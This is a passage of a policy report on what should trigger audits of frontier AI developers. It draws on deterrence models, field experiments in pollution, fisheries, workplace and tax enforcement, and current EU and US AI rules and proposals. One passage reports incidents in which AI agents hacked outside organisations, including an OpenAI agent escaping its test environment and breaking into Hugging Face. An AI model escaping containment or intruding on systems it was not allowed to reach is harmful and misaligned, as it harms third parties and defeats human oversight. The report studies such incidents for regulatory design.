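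The proposed alternative is to pay every regulator unless the government finds that it missed a violation. With a payment of 1.2, a regulator that invests ends up 0.2 ahead. One that doesn't invest attracts unsafe companies, misses them and loses the payment. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, many, but not all, regulators then invest where it is socially useful.

This seems to conflict with the inspection game, where a larger reward for catching violations reduces them. But developers in that game can't see the auditor's choice before making their own, so some violations always remain to be caught. If an audit costs $1 million and catching a violation pays $100 million, violations fall to 1% but not to zero. In Bova and colleagues' model, companies can see in advance when auditors use good methods, and they then stop violating altogether. A bounty is therefore least suitable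 for the auditing that deters best, because auditors then have no violations to be rewarded for catching.

Paying auditors for vigilance works only if the government can discover what they missed, because otherwise careless and careful auditors would be paid the same. Repeat audits by a second team would also help with this, as would checking after an incident whether an earlier audit should have found the problem.

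### Whether to announce audits

A regulator can announce its audit rate without revealing which runs it will audit, so developers learn only their odds of being audited. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that keeping the rate secret generally weakens deterrence, because people who don't see an audit policy respond to whatever rate they believe in. They assume that people don't overestimate the rate. If developers did overestimate it, secrecy would help for a time, but they would lower their estimate after a run of expected audits didn't happen.

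*Governing AI Forgetting*, the study of whether AI operators really remove people's data from trained models, compares the two approaches. In one version of its model, the auditor and the operator choose at the same time. In the other, the auditor announces how intensively it will inspect, and the operator then decides how thoroughly to remove the data.

Announcing always raises the auditor's total payoff, which combines income from fines, the cost of inspections and concern for compliance, but it can reduce compliance itself. An auditor that gives enough weight to fines and costs uses the announcement to commit itself to fewer inspections, and operators then remove data less thoroughly than under secret auditing. This doesn't happen if the auditor cares more about compliance.

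Commitment therefore helps a regulator achieve its own goals, which may differ from the public's. A law that requires an agency to publish its audit rate should also set a minimum rate, particularly if the agency keeps the fines it collects.

### Triggers that nobody uses

Some triggers require a person or a government to make an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows any member state to request a *challenge inspection* of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can block a request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Yet in the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection, while the OPCW's inspectors carried out thousands of routine ones.

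States probably avoid making challenges because a challenger may have to reveal intelligence sources, invites retaliation, and will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. Universal compliance can't be the explanation, because OPCW investigators concluded in 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in 2017, after Syria had joined the convention.

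The hit rate of such a trigger has to include the chance that somebody acts on the signal. If suspicious signs accompany 80% of violations but lead to an inspection only one time in ten, a violation has an 8% chance of triggering an inspection. An unused inspection right can still deter a state that fears somebody will eventually use it, though each year of disuse makes that fear less reasonable.

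An AI regulator would face similar pressure if its staff had to accuse a powerful company before they could audit it. Under a rule that triggers an audit automatically once a score crosses the threshold, staff don't have to decide whether to accuse anyone, and a random draw involves no accusation.

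## Field evidence from other regulated industries

Economists have studied inspections of factories, fish stalls, workplaces and tax returns, often by having regulators choose some of their targets at random. These studies measure three things: how many violations inspectors find, how firms change after being inspected (*specific deterrence*), and how firms change because they might be inspected (*general deterrence*). The deterrence condition is about general deterrence, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

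### Extra inspections at factories in Gujarat

The closest test of random against targeted inspections took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) ran with the state's pollution regulator on 960 industrial plants, nearly half of them in textiles. The regulator kept inspecting 480 plants as it saw fit. The other 480 received extra inspections, which the regulator had to assign at random.

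Recently retired staff made the extra visits, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. These visits roughly doubled annual inspections per plant, from two to four. The officials who decided how to act on an inspection report didn't know which group the plant was in, so an extra visit could lead to the same penalties as an ordinary one.

A survey team then took its own pollution readings, which it didn't share with the regulator. The table uses the estimates in the study's supplement, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

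| Pollution reading | Share of readings without extra inspections | Change due to extra inspections, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Below the legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 (−0.5 to 7.8) |
| Below twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 (−2.3 to 5.2) |
| Below five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 (−2.2 to 2.9) |
| Below ten times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 (−1.7 to 1.6) |

Doubling the inspections raised compliance slightly, if at all. Any plants that responded had probably been only a little over the limit, since the worst polluters showed no sign of change. Yet 3ie reports, from a preliminary analysis, that inspectors cited the plants with extra visits for more violations. A regulator that judged the programme by the number of violations found would have thought it a success.

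Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits achieved little because they went to the wrong plants. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections the regulator chose. But the experiment couldn't test this explanation directly, because no group of plants received extra inspections that the regulator chose, so the researchers built a model to estimate the effect of such inspections.

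In the model, the regulator receives a signal of how much each plant pollutes and distributes a fixed number of inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. Each plant then runs its pollution-control equipment if doing so costs less than the number of inspections it expects multiplied by the penalties it would avoid at each one. The researchers estimated the penalties from records of what the regulator did after each inspection, and used the random extra visits to estimate how plants respond to inspections.

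The estimates imply that half of the plants are inspected less than once a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may be inspected ten times. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. Two features of the model favour targeting. Dirtier plants face higher penalties, so an inspection gives them more reason to act. They also cut more pollution when they act, because pollution-control equipment removes a proportion of what a plant emits.

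The threefold advantage is therefore a simulated result, and some of the estimates behind it are imprecise. The supplement's main estimate is that running the equipment cuts a plant's pollution by 52%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 74%. Plants in the model can also choose whether to reduce their pollution but can't disguise it, so the simulation doesn't show how targeting would perform against firms that learn to hide violations.

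The regulator achieved this advantage with very poor information. The model splits the differences in pollution that plant characteristics and equipment don't explain into a part the regulator can observe, with a standard deviation of 0.11 on a logarithmic scale, and a part it can't, with a standard deviation of 0.87. The regulator could therefore see less than 2% of this unexplained variance. But it did know something beyond its own pollution readings. In the year after the survey, plants that the survey team had found polluting at more than five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections than compliant ones, even after accounting for the regulator's latest readings.

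The Gujarat evidence therefore supports the earlier argument that even a weak signal can make targeting worthwhile, as long as firms can't manipulate it. It also suggests that better signals are worth paying for, since Duflo and colleagues conclude that improved monitoring would reduce emissions.

Weak follow-up may be another reason the extra visits changed so little. After a reading more than five times the limit, the regulator took no action against the plant about 70% of the time, according to a regression in the supplement. A related trial changed the quality of audits rather than their number. Many of these plants already chose and paid private auditors to check them. The trial assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. 3ie reports that after two years, plants with the improved audits had lower pollution concentrations than those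 under the ordinary scheme.

The Gujarat experiment shows how plants behave when inspectors visit them more often, but it can't separate the effect of having been inspected from the effect of expecting another visit. The simulation includes general deterrence because the researchers assumed, rather than observed, that plants respond to the inspections they expect.

### Unpredictable and scheduled visits in Chile

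Each September, Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, while the fish reproduce. In 2015, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries agency to test ways of enforcing the ban (*Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, 2018). Fish vendors work in circuits, groups that move together between street markets on different days of the week. The agency sent inspectors to 83 of 106 circuits and left the other 23 without extra enforcement. Vendors caught selling hake faced a $200 fine and lost the fish.

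In 39 of the inspected circuits, inspectors kept to a regular timetable, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 am. In the other 44, they came at less predictable times. The experiment also varied how often inspectors visited, once a week for some vendors and twice for others.

The researchers measured the results by sending people posing as ordinary shoppers on about 900 visits to stalls to try to buy hake. The table shows how much more the share of stalls selling hake fell in circuits with enforcement than in circuits without it. The 95% intervals are again calculated from the published standard errors.

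| Type of enforcement | Fresh hake on display, change in percentage points | Hake in any form, change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −9.2 (−22.7 to 4.3) | −6.0 (−22.3 to 10.3) |
| Unpredictable | −24.3 (−41.2 to −7.4) | −19.2 (−37.6 to −0.8) |
| Twice a week | −6.3 (−23.2 to 10.6) | −7.0 (−25.6 to 11.6) |
| Once a week | −19.8 (−36.1 to −3.5) | −16.2 (−33.8 to 1.4) |

The two columns differ because vendors found ways around the inspections. Some hid hake in a cooler behind the stall. Others put fresh hake on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, when selling it was legal. Inspectors rarely fined these vendors. The shoppers could ask for hidden fish, and many vendors admitted to them that the "frozen" hake was fresh. Inspectors' records alone would have made enforcement look more effective than it was.

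Unpredictable visits reduced sales even after counting hidden and iced fish, while the effect of predictable visits was too small to distinguish from zero. The intervals overlap a great deal, so these figures are stronger evidence that unpredictable visits reduced sales than that they did so more than predictable visits. The vendors' behaviour adds to the evidence for unpredictable visits. Under predictable enforcement, the share of stalls with iced hake rose from 7.2% in the first half of September to 10% in the second. In markets without enforcement it fell, as expected if vendors were using up fish frozen in August. Hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other combination of frequency and predictability.

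The experiment compared unpredictable visits with predictable ones. None of the inspectors chose their targets by looking for signs of illegal sales, so the experiment didn't test suspicion-based visits, and its result doesn't conflict with the one from Gujarat. A regulator could apply both findings by auditing suspicious cases at times the developer can't foresee. The agency's records suggest that making visits unpredictable raised the programme's costs by only 10%, which came from keeping inspectors on call for longer.

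More surprisingly, weekly visits appeared to work better than twice-weekly ones, though those intervals overlap too. *Slippery Fish* (2022), a later version of the study, explains how this could happen. Vendors use past visits to estimate how often inspectors will come. Each visit raises that estimate, which discourages illegal sales, but it also teaches vendors what inspectors overlook, which helps them hide the fish better.

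The second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose a vendor gains 20 by selling hake, loses 100 if fined and can hide the fish at a cost of 4. At first the vendor doesn't know how to hide it successfully, so a 20% chance of a visit is enough to deter the sale. After enough inspections, the vendor learns to avoid half of the fines by hiding the fish. A visit then brings an expected loss of 50, and the sale is worth 16 after the cost of hiding, so the chance of a visit has to reach 32% to deter it. In AI audits, the equivalent is that each audit can make the next one less accurate. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak conclude that a regulator may do better to limit its enforcement effort even when inspections are very cheap.

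The shoppers visited stalls throughout the inspected circuits, whether or not an inspector had just been there, so the results combine specific deterrence with the effect of expecting a visit. Among vendors who were not due for inspection but worked within 10 kilometres of a circuit that was, about 4% hid or iced hake, compared with none of those further away. News of enforcement had reached vendors who might have feared they were next, but some of them responded by concealing their sales.

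### Random safety inspections at workplaces

Inspections can make the firms inspected safer. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state had picked at random for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. They found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

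In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), Johnson, Levine and Toffel studied a federal programme in which OSHA assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. They then used machine learning to predict where inspections would prevent the most injuries, and estimated that OSHA could have prevented roughly twice as many by inspecting those workplaces instead. As in Gujarat, the estimated benefit of targeting comes from simulating a policy that the agency didn't adopt, although the random inspections give the simulation a sound basis.

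Both studies measure specific deterrence. They can't measure general deterrence, because the uninspected workplaces also knew that an inspector might come. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 firms would break a rule if nobody inspected them, and that the threat of a random inspection reduces this to 100. If being inspected makes no further difference, 10% of both inspected and uninspected firms will break the rule the following year. Comparing the two groups would show no effect, even though the threat had prevented 300 violations.

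The same problem affects the estimated benefit of targeting. If OSHA concentrated on the most dangerous workplaces, employers elsewhere might take less care because they no longer expected an inspection. The estimate counts the injuries prevented at inspected workplaces but not any additional injuries that result elsewhere. A minimum rate of random inspections for all workplaces would limit those injuries.

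Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, found that American plants cut their air emissions by an average of 15% after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. The effect was stronger in industries where reducing emissions tends to be cheap. This fits the deterrence condition, in which a developer that saves less by breaking a rule is easier to deter.

General deterrence is easier to see when a regulator publicises what it finds. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson studied OSHA's press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

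### Tax audits and the threat of an audit

Tax authorities can test general deterrence by telling some taxpayers that an audit is likely. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven et al., 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it wrote to randomly chosen employees from both halves before they filed. It told some that it would certainly audit them and others that the chance was 50%.

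The audits found almost no evasion on income that an employer or bank had also reported to the authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported. People who had been audited declared more self-reported income the next year, which is specific deterrence. People who received a letter also declared more, especially if the letter said an audit was certain. Neither audits nor letters changed what people declared of the income that someone else had already reported.

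*No Taxation without Information* (2013) describes a similar test in Chile, with two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 firms. Announcing extra monitoring had less effect on transactions that left a paper trail. In both countries, the threat of an audit mattered most where the tax authority had no independent record. An AI regulator could expect audits to add more where it relies on a developer's own account of its safety tests than where it has a reliable count of the developer's chips.

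A letter announcing a possible audit gives its recipient a specific probability just before a decision, whereas most firms under an ordinary audit policy have to guess. The Danish and Chilean experiments therefore show that people respond when they are told an audit is more likely, but not that they notice every change in the audit rate.

The clearest evidence that detection doesn't guarantee deterrence comes from Pakistan. Its tax authority used to choose firms for audit by risk criteria, but taxpayers challenged this in court, partly on the grounds that the criteria were secret and probably discriminatory. While the cases were pending, the authority had to choose firms by computerised ballot, in public and with taxpayers' representatives present. *Detection Without Deterrence* (Best, Shah and Waseem, 2021) studies these random audits from 2013 to 2015, which were drawn from everyone who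 filed value-added tax returns.

The auditors found evasion at about a third of firms, and those firms had evaded around 40% of the tax they owed on average. The evasion rate was 7% among the largest quarter of firms and more than 50% among the rest. The authority had picked the firms at random, so these are unbiased estimates of how much evasion the auditors could detect.

Yet being audited had no measurable effect on firms' later tax returns. Best and colleagues compared more than ten items, including sales, costs and tax due, and found no difference between audited and unaudited firms in the short or long run. The same was true of firms that auditors had found to owe tax, and the estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

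That finding concerns only firms the authority had audited. Best and colleagues' *A Bird in the Hand*, a later version of the study, also examines general deterrence. When the authority switched from random selection to a published targeting rule, some firms became more likely to be audited than others. The study finds no evidence that firms responded to their chance of being audited. It also estimates that a better rule using the same information could have detected 50% more unpaid tax. Better targeting in Pakistan could therefore have detected much more unpaid tax without necessarily deterring violations.

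One likely reason is that firms rarely had to pay. Auditors' findings went through adjudication and appeals, and the authority recovered only 22% of the unpaid tax it detected. It audited about 5% of firms in a typical year. So a firm that evaded $100 could expect to lose only about $1.10 (5% × 22% × $100), before any penalties, even if auditors never missed anything. The deterrence condition predicts very little response to random or targeted audits when the expected loss is that small.

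The 2021 paper offers a further explanation. Sales to other businesses are hard to conceal because they leave records, while sales to consumers leave few. If firms are nearly certain that they would be caught hiding business sales but would get away with hiding consumer sales, a modest change in the expected chance of detection won't affect which sales they hide. Best and colleagues recommend fewer but more intensive audits, designed to change what firms believe about the chance of detection.

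Results from other countries are mixed. Of four earlier studies of random tax audits in the United States and Britain, two found that audits improved later compliance and two found no effect. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, which studies ordinary audits rather than random ones, finds a lasting increase in the income taxpayers reported after an audit, but no increase when the audit had found nothing to correct. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) point out that the basic economic model offers little guidance on how audits affect later behaviour. A taxpayer who already knew the audit rate and how good the auditors were would learn nothing from being audited, while one who had been guessing might become more or less cautious.

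### Applying the results to a few large AI developers

Street vendors adapted to inspections within a month. A large AI developer could learn what auditors overlook at least as quickly, because it has lawyers, engineers and a record of every previous audit. An AI regulator should therefore vary its methods as well as its timing. If auditors asked for the same logs and reran the same safety tests every time, a developer would know which records had to be in order.

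Penalties would also be hard to collect from AI developers. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to contest a finding for years, and the maximum fines in California and New York are small. Pakistan's experience suggests that adding auditors would then detect more violations without making them less attractive. The court challenge there also suggests that audit triggers are open to legal attack. A regulator has good reasons to keep its risk scores secret, but developers could challenge secret scores as arbitrary or discriminatory, and a public random draw is easier to defend.

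The size of the benefit from targeting is much less likely to carry over to AI. In Gujarat and at OSHA, the benefit came largely from finding the worst cases among hundreds or thousands of sites that the agency knew little about. An AI regulator already knows which few companies matter and would probably audit each of them every year. It would choose among training runs, reports and data centres within those companies. There is no field evidence on how much a trigger helps with that choice, so the threefold advantage in Gujarat shouldn't be used as a forecast.

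Specific and general deterrence are also harder to separate when the regulator audits the same companies repeatedly. A leading AI developer that has just been audited is one of the most likely targets of the next audit, whereas a polluting plant may never be inspected again. The managers who dealt with one audit will often decide whether to break a rule in the next training run. Studies of how audited firms behave are therefore more relevant to AI than to an industry with thousands of firms.

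An AI regulator could hardly run experiments like these itself, though, because there are so few developers. Chile's trial covered 106 circuits, and the intervals around its estimates were still wide. Suppose a regulator increased audits at five of ten developers, and one of those five then broke a rule, compared with three of the other five. The audits might appear to have cut violations by two-thirds, but if they made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about 26% of the time. Randomising across training runs would give a larger sample, but runs at the same company aren't independent, because a developer that expects more audits of one run can move the violation to another.

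The regulator would also need to know about violations that its own auditors had missed. The researchers in Gujarat took their own pollution readings, and those in Chile sent undercover shoppers to ask for fish. Undercover shoppers could not find an AI developer's unreported training run. Repeat audits by a second team would be the nearest equivalent, but they would cost far more than sending shoppers to a market, and the developer would know about them.

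## Triggers and routine checks in AI rules and proposals

The laws that now apply to frontier AI developers mostly trigger examinations after events such as incidents or complaints. EU law on large online platforms instead schedules them by calendar date, and several proposals would keep auditors inside AI companies permanently. The EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws do not select developers at random. Random selection has so far appeared mainly in proposals, such as the plans for exported chips and for comprehension audits.

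To deter violations, audits triggered by incidents or alerts need those signals to distinguish violators from compliant companies well, and random audits need a high enough rate. If every company is audited yearly or has a permanent team of auditors, there is no selection to get right, and deterrence depends on whether the auditors find the violation.

### Alerts, requests and evaluations under the EU's AI Act

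The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Three articles of the EU AI Act govern when the Office can examine a model or its developer.

Under Article 90, a scientific panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the Act's criteria for "systemic risk", which bring stricter duties. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. EU rules require at least a simple majority for an alert, which would be 31 votes if every member took part. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to.

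A qualified alert is therefore a trigger that depends on two human decisions: the panel must vote for the alert, and the Commission must act on it. Suppose that 80% of violations produce signs the panel could notice, that it votes for an alert in half of those cases, and that the Commission acts on half of the alerts. The hit rate is then 20%. The panel also depends on others for much of its evidence. It can gather information on its own initiative and ask the Commission to request documents from a developer, but Article 90 gives it no right to inspect a company.

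*Article 91* lets the Commission request the documents that the Act obliges developers to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission doesn't have to suspect a violation first, so it could apparently send such requests to every developer each year, or to a random sample, without a change in the law. But it would receive the developer's own account, and the threat of a fine for incorrect or misleading answers deters false ones only if the Commission can discover that they are false.

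*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so to assess compliance if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks this way, "in particular" after a qualified alert, which seems to leave room for evaluations without one. A weakness of the first ground is that a developer may avoid an evaluation by sending complete but false documents, and may lose nothing by doing so.

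*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) says that access during an evaluation may include source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and everything the developer's own employees can access. The Commission may also require the developer to turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn which tests and files interest the evaluators.

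The same regulation lets the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. For the worst harms, this power could matter more than a later fine because it can stop a release.

### How the Commission has used these powers

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on alerts for the year before its full powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel that sends them until June 2026, so no alerts could be sent for about ten months of that year.

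Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, puts the number of recipients at more than 30. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, describes two parallel tracks, one on the safety of the most advanced models and one on copyright and transparency. The second concentrated on companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

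The safety track resembles a routine check, since having an advanced model isn't suspicious. The second track partly used a developer's silence as a trigger, which is sensible because outsiders would otherwise have nothing to flag about a developer that publishes little.

*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent a second round of requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after two sets of incidents in which their AI agents hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

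The scientific panel contributed questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the companies had to describe every instance in which a model breached containment, say whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since. Asking for every instance extends the examination beyond the known incidents, but it relies on the companies to report the others themselves. The Commission's account of the 23 November meeting doesn't mention a qualified alert.

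Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories want the Commission to follow its requests for documents with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. In terms of the deterrence condition, they are asking for higher audit accuracy, which more requests for documents wouldn't provide.

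It is also disputed whether the Act covers the incidents, which happened during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, even a good trigger would do little to deter careless testing before release, because a proven lapse couldn't lead to a penalty under the Act.

### Yearly audits of online platforms

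The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, whether or not anyone suspects them of a violation. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the company met its obligations, and the company must respond to any recommendations. The AI Act has no equivalent duty for general-purpose models.

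A yearly audit does not use separation or a random rate to choose its targets. When each audit covers a single round, as in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a company that knows the date can behave well only for that round. If the auditor instead examines the whole year's records, the company has no unaudited period in which to misbehave. It can still use the advance notice to alter those records, so annual audits are best suited to conduct that leaves evidence the company can't rewrite.

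Auditors also can't review all of the millions of decisions a large platform makes about users' posts, so they have to check a sample. The choice between targeted and random selection arises again within the company.

### Incident reports and subpoenas in the United States

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, will require incident reports within 72 hours.

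The incident-reporting duties depend on warning signs that clearly distinguish violators from compliant developers, and a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident has no effect if the developer never looks for one. California's quarterly summaries are a regularly scheduled check, but the developer writes them and the law doesn't require an outside auditor to confirm them.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates on what the company is doing about it. But the law's special protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which reduces the number of people likely to speak up and the chance that a violation is discovered. According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has set up its own whistleblower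 tool, a complaint tool, and a channel for companies that build on others' models.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has investigated AI developers without an AI-specific law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer-protection violations, in an investigation it began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

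The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which lets it compel evidence that a company wouldn't volunteer. This should make audits more accurate. But the power can trigger reviews of only some AI safety problems. A deception case requires a statement that misled people, so a developer that publishes detailed safety commitments is more exposed than one that promises nothing. The agency also has no duty to review developers on a schedule, so it may never examine a company that avoids incidents and complaints.

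### Three federal proposals

Three major proposals for regulating frontier AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in what would trigger an examination.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Because this check is routine, the regulator doesn't need to work out which developers are dishonest to decide whom to examine. It does need to notice unapproved releases, which should be fairly easy. A rule tied to release may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even though that model could be doing much of the company's research.

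Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed *independent verification organisations*. These private auditors would review the developers' risk management and report to federal overseers (Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*). The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer. Auditors could still check whether a developer follows its own policies, but a developer with undemanding policies would have little to violate.

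The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Liability increases what a developer loses if caught, so evaluators can deter violations with a lower probability of detection.

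### Continuous access

Brundage and colleagues' two highest assurance levels also involve a long-term presence, and at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include the assumptions they depend on, and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an audit of a model's safeguards might expire when the developer changes them. This removes a developer's freedom under yearly audits to pass an audit and then relax.

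The EU is considering something similar. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. In these evaluations, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. Basic questions are still open, including whether access should be continuous or periodic and on what grounds a company could delay publication of the results.

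AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes *whole-lab inspection*, the most extensive of these checks, as a way for the United States and China to verify limits on AI development. Inspectors would work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. AI systems could search this material for possible violations. According to the article, this requires no new technology because most AI companies already monitor their own work closely.

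*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines standing access with triggered inspections. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to AI chips in monitored facilities, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips anywhere else. Governments would look for hidden chips using whistleblowers, power monitoring and challenge inspections.

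Permanent presence covers only the sites inspectors know about, so the rest need some other method. The 16-chip limit also leaves a gap. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and Parshall estimated that a run ten times that size would need 13 hidden sites. If the number of sites keeps falling in proportion to the size of the run, a run just above the proposed ban would need only two, each small enough to be legal without monitoring.

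### Why a small number of developers changes the problem

An AI regulator could audit every frontier developer, unlike a tax authority, which can't audit every taxpayer. Suppose the 1,000 training runs in the running example belong to ten companies with 100 runs each. If a continuous audit costs $5 million a year per company, in line with Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate for the higher levels, auditing all ten would cost $50 million, about as much as the 47 separate level-2 audits the regulator needed with a moderately good trigger and far less than the $250 million for random audits.

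Every company is then certain to be audited, but a given violation may still go unexamined, because resident auditors have to choose which runs, records and decisions to examine closely. If they can closely examine 20 of a company's 100 runs and choose them at random, a single bad run has a 20% chance of selection, the same chance as if the regulator had randomly drawn 200 of the 1,000 runs from outside.

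The team's presence makes an extra check cheaper and probably more accurate, because the team already has access and knows the systems. The team can also compare the register of runs with the total computing used to help detect unreported runs. Because all the violations are at one company, finding one may expose the others. If five of the 100 runs break the rule, 20 random checks have a 68% chance of including at least one of the five.

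How much auditors need to sample depends on what they are checking. A developer makes only a few major release decisions a year, so auditors can review them all. Logs have far too many entries to read, so auditors have to sample them. The number of training runs falls in between, and for those it makes sense to combine triggered audits with a minimum rate of random ones.

Whole-lab inspection would use computing power as a trigger for review. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check them for prohibited research. This relies on prohibited research needing a lot of computing power. Research into better training methods often needs very few chips, so checking only the biggest jobs could miss much of the research that matters.

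Requiring a minimum number of random checks would help catch small prohibited jobs. Suppose a laboratory runs 5,050 jobs a month, and inspectors check the 50 largest plus 100 of the other 5,000 at random. A small prohibited job has only a 2% chance of being checked, but developing a new method usually takes many experiments. If it took 30 such jobs, the chance that inspectors checked at least one would be about 45%. If deterring the violation requires a 20% chance of detection, that is enough as long as inspectors would recognise at least about half of these projects from the jobs they saw.

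The table groups the main arrangements by what starts an examination. The last column gives the condition that each arrangement's choice of target depends on. Every arrangement also needs accurate audits and a sufficient penalty.

| Arrangement | What starts an examination | Status in early December 2026 | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, qualified alert | Suspicion by the scientific panel | In force | Good separation |
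| AI Act, information request | The Commission's decision | In use since August | Neither if every developer gets one, otherwise good separation |
| AI Act, evaluation | Insufficient information or a systemic risk | In force | Mostly good separation |
| Digital Services Act audit | Calendar date | In force for large platforms | Neither |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Incident report, or a whistleblower in California | In force in California, from January 2027 in New York | Good separation |
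| FTC investigation | The agency's decision | Under way | Good separation |
| MONITOR Act | Planned release | Proposed | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act | Standing duty to retain an auditor | Proposed | Neither |
| SAFE AI Act | Permanent presence | Discussion draft | Neither for companies, either one inside them |
| Whole-lab inspection | Permanent presence, largest jobs first | Proposed | Good separation inside the company |
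| Comprehension audits | Random draw, with some targeting | Proposed | Adequate random rate |

### Cost and secrecy

A shortage of staff is a stronger objection than cost to permanent audits of a few very large companies. Before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. That is little more than one person for each of the 30 or so companies that received requests in August. Even if those 40 worked only on ten companies, each company would have four people, which is not many to follow a laboratory's work every day. The regulator could concentrate on the most advanced developers and use triggers or random audits for the others, but it would then need to notice when one of them caught up.

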